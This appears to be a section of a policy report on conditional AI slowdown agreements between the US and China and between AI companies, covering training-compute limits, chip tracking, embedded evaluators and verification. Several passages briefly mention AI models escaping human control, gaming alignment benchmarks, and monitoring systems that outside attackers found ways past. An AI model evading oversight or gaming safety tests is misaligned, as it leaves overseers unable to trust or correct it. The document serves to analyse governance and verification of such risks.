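The draft prohibits any new training run that uses more than 10^24 FLOP (basic arithmetic operations). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The upper limit is low enough to rule out repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

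To enforce these limits, the parties would find existing AI chips, track new ones and put any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At roughly 10^15 operations a second each, they would need about two years to reach the upper limit but only a week to reach the lower one. The chip rule would therefore help enforce the ban on large runs much more than the approval requirement for medium ones.

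A limit on training runs also weakens over time, because better algorithms need less computing for the same result. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a run just under the limit would produce a model that once needed 81 times as much computing. After two and a half years, a single chip could do the work of the original 16, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Progress can also come in jumps, as it did with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which saved about two years' worth of computing by itself.

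For this reason the draft also bans some research, though it acknowledges that banning research is normally a bad idea. It argues that the ban can be narrow because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the work. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would check that the medium-sized runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had continued the banned research.

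An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would run the agreement. Each country would keep its own means of checking the other instead of relying on neutral inspectors. The restrictions could last for decades. Before lifting them, the parties might require years of proven success in aligning AI, agreement among experts that the methods work, and a single internationally monitored project to build superintelligence.

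Critics may fear that an agreement to track chips and monitor scientists could lead to tyranny. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but they think the present course is more dangerous, because if a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This argument is strongest for countries whose courts and parliaments can restrain the monitors. In China, the agreement would give new powers to a state that already faces few such restraints.

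The draft quickly became outdated. It is meant to stop development before AI can automate AI research, but by November 2026 Anthropic had announced that it had met its own threshold for automated research. Once such systems exist, limiting training is not enough, because people can use a finished model to find better algorithms. The parties would also have to control how people use models, which Scher and colleagues say requires much more invasive measures.

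### Pausing first and then negotiating

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to stop AI research and development before reaching a deal. Lifland writes that the government should then "try very hard" to negotiate an international slowdown. The project would accept either the draft agreement or its own scenario, Plan A.

Plan A is less strict than the draft agreement. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* introduces it as a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint regulatory regime the linchpin of the plan. Companies in several countries keep improving their models, but slowly, in what the plan calls a "verified slowdown" (quoted in Axios, *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, 2026). "We're not exactly de-growthers," the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo,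 told Semafor. The deal bans runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo. Research on aligning and controlling AI continues (*A short summary of AI 2040*).

The fallback, Plan B, applies only if the talks fail and the Chinese Communist Party seems determined to race to superintelligence "come what may". The United States would then resume AI development as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

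How much the United States could slow down depends on its lead and on China's pace. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and is willing to let China catch up in three years. If China keeps its full pace, American developers can work at 75% of theirs, for a total delay of nine months. If American measures cut China's pace by a fifth, American developers can work at 55%, for a total delay of about 16 months. In this example, slowing China adds about seven months, almost as much as the lead itself provides. But slowing China through sabotage or tighter chip controls would make it harder to return to negotiations.

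The condition for ending the pause is the weakest part of the plan because it depends on judging China's intentions. China could keep talking without agreeing or refusing while its companies caught up. Under Lifland's wording, neither failed talks nor continued Chinese training would be enough to end the pause, since the training might reflect caution rather than determination. In practice, the size of the US lead would set a deadline of some months for the pause. A president following this plan could announce the deadline at the start, along with the evidence of Chinese restraint that would extend it.

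### What is conditional about the Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in Time magazine in 2024. Countries, including at least the United States and China, would agree now to halt unsafe training later if AI came too close to escaping human control. The treaty's main condition is therefore the danger from AI, not the behaviour of rivals. It has the same form as Karnofsky's if-then commitments, except that states would make the commitments instead of companies.

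The treaty makes each country's commitment depend on the other's, because neither has a duty to stop until both have signed. After that, the same finding of danger requires both to stop. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, presents a fuller version. Developers whose training runs exceed a set amount of computing would face audits of their models, information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

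A government that doubts the danger can sign such a treaty without giving up much immediately, since it expects never to have to stop. The treaty may therefore be easier to obtain than the other two proposals. Inspectors could also start work before either country had to stop, which would give both countries practice in verifying each other's claims.

The difficulty would be deciding when a model had become too dangerous. Like Anthropic under its old policy, a government might get ambiguous test results and have a strong reason not to declare that a model had crossed the threshold. If the American institute found a model too dangerous and the Chinese institute disagreed, each country might suspect the other of using the science to get ahead in AI.

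Scher and colleagues argue against waiting for a danger signal. They say that nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop a dangerous ability, and that a halt has to come before anyone trains such a model. Delay also lets chips spread to more places, which makes them harder to find. Supporters of a conditional treaty could set the threshold low enough to leave a margin, but signatories would give up more under a lower threshold. By late 2026, OpenAI had rated a model Critical for cyberattacks, so a cautious threshold might require a halt as soon as the treaty took effect.

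### Cheating and the short lead

Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they reject voluntary declarations and want the parties to locate chips through intelligence work, supply records and inspections. They are more confident about catching secret violations than about preventing open ones. A country that keeps its chips can leave the agreement and start a large training run almost at once. If the parties destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI. They accept the shorter warning time in order to propose a deal that governments might sign.

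A short warning time is less dangerous when both sides have one. If China left the agreement, the United States could restart its own programme just as quickly, so China would gain only what it could do before the Americans noticed. The greater danger is that a government comes to believe a secret project is close to success. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might then have to choose whether to tolerate the risk that it succeeds or abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

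Amodei hopes the short American lead leaves enough time for a domestic slowdown to work, while Lifland doubts it. The answer depends mainly on how long alignment takes. If one extra year would make the risks very small, the United States might be able to take that year without falling behind China, and a deal would be helpful but not essential. No plausible lead would be long enough if the work takes ten years.

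### Third countries and openly released models

A deal between the United States and China would give other countries a chance to catch up. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join, because the two countries together could offer them security and access to computing for permitted uses, and could impose sanctions on those that refused. Export controls on chips would apply mainly to countries outside the agreement. If a state still tried to build superintelligence, members could escalate to "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project.

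Those means could include force, and a country that sees superintelligence as an ordinary commercial product would regard an attack on its data centres as aggression. Even a country that accepted the danger might object to two rivals deciding who may do research. The sanctions would also work only while the United States and China agreed on whom to punish, and each might be tempted to overlook its allies' projects.

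Openly released models cause a different problem, because no government can recall a model once people have copied its files. A pause would leave these models available to anyone, including researchers in countries that had not signed. The draft allows this on the assumption that current models are safe enough to use, and restricts the computing needed to train better ones. That assumption gets weaker with each release. If a developer published a model that could do AI research well, thousands of small groups could use it to look for more efficient algorithms, and the limit of 16 chips would not stop them. Well before agreeing on the rest of a conditional slowdown, the parties would therefore need a rule on which models companies may release openly.

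### Whether a pause would look serious or weak

An American pause might show China that Washington was serious, as Lifland hopes. But Chinese leaders might instead conclude that Washington was frightened enough to make further concessions, or that American companies needed time to fix a problem and were presenting the delay as an offer. Eisenhower suspected the Soviet Union of similar motives in 1958.

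An article from a Fudan University centre on AI governance examines the commercial interests and political considerations behind Anthropic's policy proposals, and how far the company's safety claims differ from its concrete interests. Chinese readers who look for such motives may see an appeal for mutual restraint as another way to protect American companies, particularly while the chip controls continue. Washington had introduced new restrictions on AI chips by the time of the Shenzhen summit, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

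In a letter to Singapore's Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser argued that China was unlikely to negotiate after Amodei had called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The adviser cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. Political leaders may care more about chips than about insults, and the study did not test them.

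A rough calculation shows why supporters would accept the risk of looking weak. Suppose a six-month American pause either leads to a deal that delays superintelligence by ten years, as in Plan A, or fails and uses up six months of the American lead. If a year of lead is worth the same as a year of delay, the pause is worthwhile when the chance of a deal exceeds about 5%. If losing the lead is ten times as bad, the required chance rises to one in three. Much of the argument between hawks and advocates of a pause is about how to weigh lead against delay. As with a single company's pause, the required chance is higher if the other side might agree to a deal without a pause.

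### Evidence of Chinese willingness

Chinese official statements have been more favourable to cooperation than Trump's. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced the September agreement as a consensus between the two leaders. Two days later, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)). While Trump dismissed fears about AI, Xi said at the Washington summit that the technology must develop under human control (Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026)). He repeated the point in Shenzhen and called on the two countries to coordinate on safety.

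In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay weakens the claim that Chinese leaders would not understand why anyone wanted a slowdown. It also makes it easier for Chinese officials and scientists to discuss the danger openly.

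None of these statements includes an offer to slow down. China gives up nothing by calling for coordination, and a country that is behind has an interest in persuading the leader to be careful. China also wants to lead. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, its State Council set a goal in 2017 of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The same article argues that Americans have misread China's priorities and that talk of a race has damaged cooperation. If so, Washington's approach may be part of the reason for the Chinese refusal that Amodei predicted in January.

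Neither government has proposed a conditional slowdown to the other in a form that requires an answer. The United States could test China's willingness at little risk by offering to report its largest training runs if China reported its own. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with such transparency measures and adding limits later, and the September dialogue already gives the two countries a place to discuss them. If China refused to exchange even that information, its refusal would be much stronger evidence for the sceptics than its silence on a pause that the United States has never proposed.

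## What rivals can observe about each other

If the United States and China told each other about their largest training runs, each would still need a way to check the other's claims. Companies that make their restraint conditional on a competitor's have the same problem. A commitment to match a rival's restraint can depend on up to four facts about that rival.

| What a party must know | Best evidence | Usual delay | Main uncertainty |
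|---|---|---|---|
| How capable the rival's released models are | Public tests | Days or weeks after release | Different tests give different gaps |
| How capable its unreleased models are | Company disclosures and evaluators' reports | Weeks or months | The company largely decides what to disclose |
| Whether it is training | Company statements, satellite images and energy use | Varies | The same chips can train models or serve customers |
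| Whether its safeguards work | Outside attacks on them, and reviews of risk reports | Weeks or months | Finding no flaw does not prove that none exists |

Anthropic has promised to delay when it has a clear lead, and whether it has one depends mostly on rivals' unreleased models. A promise to stop training when others stop depends on whether those rivals are training, which is much harder for outsiders to see.

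### The gap between released models

Anyone can buy access to released models and give them the same tests. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026) uses benchmark scores to estimate how far downloadable models trail the best closed ones by public release date. The best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A condition that refers to a "close" rival therefore needs to specify which abilities count.

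These figures leave out the models that companies use only internally. If progress is steady, the real gap equals the public gap plus the time the leader holds models back before release, minus the time the follower does. Suppose the public gap is three months and the leader holds its models back for two. The real gap is then five months if the follower releases its models at once, and zero if it holds them back for five months.

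SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes two successors to Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff were already using one of them, the unreleased "Model 2", heavily in the summer of 2026. The company's risk report described its models as of 15 July but came out in August, so rivals learned of Model 2 about a month late, a delay equal to a third of a three-month lead.

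*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, by the evaluator METR, gives the widest outside look at internal models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test models they used internally and read the models' written reasoning. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had "no editorial control" over the report. METR published the report on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment ended on 16 March.

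### OpenAI's pretraining record

A company can also publish evidence about its own progress. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated from the record that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict how models improve with more computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

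The record let competitors learn things about OpenAI's research that they could not learn by testing its products. It also makes it harder for Anthropic to claim clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model. But a sevenfold change in how fast loss falls does not imply a sevenfold change in how fast abilities improve, and competitors cannot tell from loss whether a model can design its successor or attack a network.

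Rivals cannot run their own models on OpenAI's private code to compare results, and OpenAI chose what to release and when. A company may show fast progress to impress investors or slow progress to make rivals relax, so a voluntary disclosure is hard to interpret without knowing its purpose.

Regular disclosure would be more useful for a conditional commitment. Each developer could promise to report every quarter its models' loss on a hidden text held by a shared evaluator. The results would be comparable across developers, and a developer that had paused pretraining should have no new base model to report. The figures would still not reflect improvements from later stages of training.

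### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are supposed to see what a company does not publish. Amodei wants them to assess a company's training processes as well as its finished models. He cites banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

Anthropic announced the first team on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment, desks, and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with others, including Hugging Face. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive.

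METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's consent, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require the team to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The terms of METR's work during the autumn varied considerably from one assessment to the next.

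| Published | Subject | What METR had to go on | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Research ability of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, and ten business days of testing | Could review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |
| 20 October | Risk from misaligned models | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but did neither |
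| 5 November | How much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research | Extensive non-public data | Could redact non-public information, and did |

The September evaluation relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, though METR (2026) also ran a few tests of its own. By November METR had much more to examine but could publish little of it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

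Sometimes a rival needs only an evaluator's confirmation, not the evidence itself. For example, OpenAI has to know whether Anthropic kept its 14-day waiting period to decide whether to match it. An evaluator could confirm this from usage logs without revealing how Anthropic trains its models. An evaluator working inside several companies could check each of them this way.

Redactions hinder rivals more when a report's conclusion is a matter of judgement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. Publicly, Anthropic claimed a speed-up of less than two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought it "plausible we do exceed this factor". METR's access revealed this difference. But METR and Anthropic researchers were themselves very unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence,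 and a competitor's experts could not examine it and form their own view.

### Whether the evaluator is independent

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank supervisor has the power of the state.

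Money seems a smaller problem than these ties. METR is funded by donations, though AI companies give it free access to models, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. Staffing is a more serious problem than money, since six people cannot track everything that several thousand employees do. They can check a narrow promise, such as a halt to pretraining, much more thoroughly than a broad promise to develop AI responsibly.

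Anthropic's power to end the arrangement with its evaluators matters less than Gyges suggests if rivals would immediately learn that it had done so. A company that expelled its evaluators during a joint pause would alarm the other participants, who could resume development. The greater danger is that a company keeps its evaluators but quietly restricts what they can see. A law would limit both risks, and Lifland supports Amodei's proposal to make embedded evaluators mandatory for every frontier developer.

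Rivals that share an evaluator also have to trust it with their secrets. METR (2026) says it restricts information about an unreleased model to the researchers who work on it directly, and they refer to the model only by a codename. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with access to every leading developer would be a more valuable target than any single developer.

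### METR's October review

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) tested whether an informed outsider could confirm that a frontier developer was safe. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The reviewers worked from the internal version of the report, so they saw more than the public but did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic announced that month.

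The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

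In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on a different part of Anthropic's February report, which covered the risk that AI could automate research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the report. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". In both reviews, the company's conclusion was probably correct but its argument was inadequate.

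If a review would probably miss a problem, passing it adds little confidence. Suppose a developer is 70% confident that a rival is safe before a review, and safe companies pass the review 95% of the time.

| Chance that an unsafe company passes | Confidence in one rival after it passes | Confidence that three such rivals are all safe |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 79% | 49% |
| 10% | 96% | 88% |

Anthropic's Appendix A requires strong evidence about every close competitor. A rival that applied this test to Anthropic in October would have had to conclude that Anthropic did not meet it. Anthropic had been unusually open, so a company that shares less information would find the condition even harder to meet. METR agreed mainly because capabilities were limited, which becomes less reassuring with each new model.

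Better access alone would not solve this. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" safety is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but a model may have learned only to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra proposes publishing the evidence about risk so that experts can develop shared standards instead of relying on an evaluator's opaque judgement. Competition pushes companies to withhold this evidence, as the November redactions show.

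Conditions about specific practices are easier to check. For example, METR can attack a company's monitoring system and report whether the system catches the attack. Its staff spent three weeks doing this at Anthropic in March, and a METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI in October. METR's *Updates* record that both exercises found new vulnerabilities. A matching condition could require each developer to undergo such a test twice a year and fix any vulnerabilities within a month of finding them. Rivals could then know whether a company had done what it promised, though this would not prove the company safe.

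### Whether a rival is training

An evaluator inside a company can look at its training schedule and computing records. Governments that distrust each other will rarely allow each other that access, so researchers have proposed ways to check that a pause is being kept from outside or with limited access.

| Method | What it could confirm | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres and chip sales records | How many chips a party has and where | Usable once governments agree to share records | The size and location of its computing capacity |
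| On-site inspections | That the declared chips are present, or switched off | Usable for counting chips, but not yet for checking their work confidentially | Data-centre design, and training methods if inspectors see the records |
| Reporting built into chips | Location, hours of use and perhaps the type of work | Early location checks exist, while reports on the work need more research | Whatever the chip reports |
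| Monitoring devices attached to chips | Whether the work matches what the owner declared | Still in research | Little, if the device gives only a yes or no |
| Satellite images and energy data | New sites, their size and roughly how much power they use | In use now | Little that others cannot already see |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden projects and the intentions behind them | Usable where the law protects those who speak | Anything an employee knows |

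Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concluded that states could eventually combine six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. A party that defeats one check may still be caught by another. However, many of the technologies did not yet exist, or no one had seriously tried to break them.

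Location checks are the most developed part of chip-based reporting. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in. A chip's location does not reveal what it is doing. The 2025 paper on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees proposes sealing a second processor in with each AI chip to check the chip's work against agreed rules. This would require new hardware, and each government would have to trust that the other had not built in a weakness.

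Large construction projects are easy to spot in satellite images, and Epoch AI has combined such images with building permits to track the largest data centres. But neither satellite images nor electricity bills show whether a data centre is training models or serving customers. A developer that stopped training might use the spare chips to answer more users' questions, in which case its power use would hardly change. A pause is therefore easiest to check from outside if the developer turns the chips off, but that is also the most expensive kind of pause.

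Which of these methods are useful depends on the size of the banned training run. A site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, could complete a run of 10^24 operations in about seven hours. That is the upper limit in the agreement Scher and colleagues drafted. A run 500 times larger would take about 145 days. If inspectors visited on five random days in a year and always recognised a run in progress, they would have a 92% chance of catching the large run and less than a 1% chance of catching the small one. Occasional inspections could therefore support a ban on the very largest runs, but a limit as low as 10^24 needs continuous monitoring or fewer chips.

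None of this helps with undeclared sites, where the people who work there may be the best source of information. Suppose a secret programme employs 100 people and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 39%, just above the one-in-three chance that was enough for deterrence in the two-developer example. With 1,000 employees, it exceeds 99%. These figures assume that people decide independently, but a state that punishes informants can lower everyone's chance of reporting. Whistleblowers will therefore reveal more about some countries than others, which makes them a poor basis for an agreement that has to treat both sides equally.

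Most of the tools for checking whether American companies have paused already exist. Embedded evaluators could confirm within days that OpenAI or Anthropic had stopped a declared training run. The methods ready for use between the United States and China can count chips and find large sites, but methods that could confirm how the chips are being used still need development.

### Who has to prove what

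Evidence about rivals will often be incomplete, so a commitment should specify what happens when nobody can tell whether rivals have met its condition. Anthropic and OpenAI both require evidence before departing from their defaults. If a rival publishes nothing about its safeguards, Anthropic therefore has no duty to delay, and OpenAI has no right to use its adjustment clause.

The fairest arrangement in a joint pause is for each party to prove what it easily can. A developer can open its own records, so it should have to show that its declared data centres are complying, and a missed report should count against it. Because it cannot prove that it has no secret site, anyone who accuses it of having one should first have to produce some evidence, such as an unexplained building or a witness. The accused would then have to explain that evidence or admit inspectors.

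How strong the evidence must be depends on how much each side fears being left behind. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is cheating, and a monitoring system detects 60% of breaches and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no breach. An alarm would then raise the chance of cheating to about 57%. In the two-developer example, if there will be no further chance to catch the breach in time, the developer should leave the pause when the chance of cheating exceeds 67% if being left behind is worth 0, or 22% if it is worth −6. The alarm is therefore enough reason to leave only in the second case.

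| Evidence | Chance that the rival is cheating | If being left behind is worth 0 | If it is worth −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 4% | Stay | Stay |
| One alarm | 57% | Stay | Leave |
| One alarm, then an independent check finds nothing | 36% | Stay | Leave |
| Two independent alarms | 94% | Leave | Leave |

Both developers respond sensibly to the same alarm, though one withdraws from the agreement and the other stays. If the agreement allows withdrawal on "credible evidence" of a breach, the parties would not discover this disagreement until the first alarm. They could settle it beforehand by naming the checks that count and requiring at least two to indicate a breach. The more fearful developer would then accept a risk it dislikes, and might ask for better monitoring in return.

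METR's November findings about Anthropic are an example of an ambiguous sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review 113 days after 15 July. A competitor three months behind Anthropic on that date could have reached Anthropic's July level before learning that the threshold might have been crossed.

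An agreement could handle such a sign in stages. The developer in question would have a week to explain it, and the evaluators would get any further access they asked for. Until the evaluators reported, the developer would suspend only the disputed work, and its rivals could prepare to restart but not begin. The inquiry would have to take much less time than the lead it was meant to protect, perhaps three weeks when the companies are three months apart.

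Some inquiries will be inconclusive, and the agreement has to provide for that. Continuing the pause unchanged would give a developer a reason to keep its records unclear, while ending it would give any party that wants to leave a reason to raise doubts. The agreement can avoid both extremes by requiring the developer that could not clear itself to accept closer monitoring, and by allowing the others to resume a specified amount of work if it refuses.
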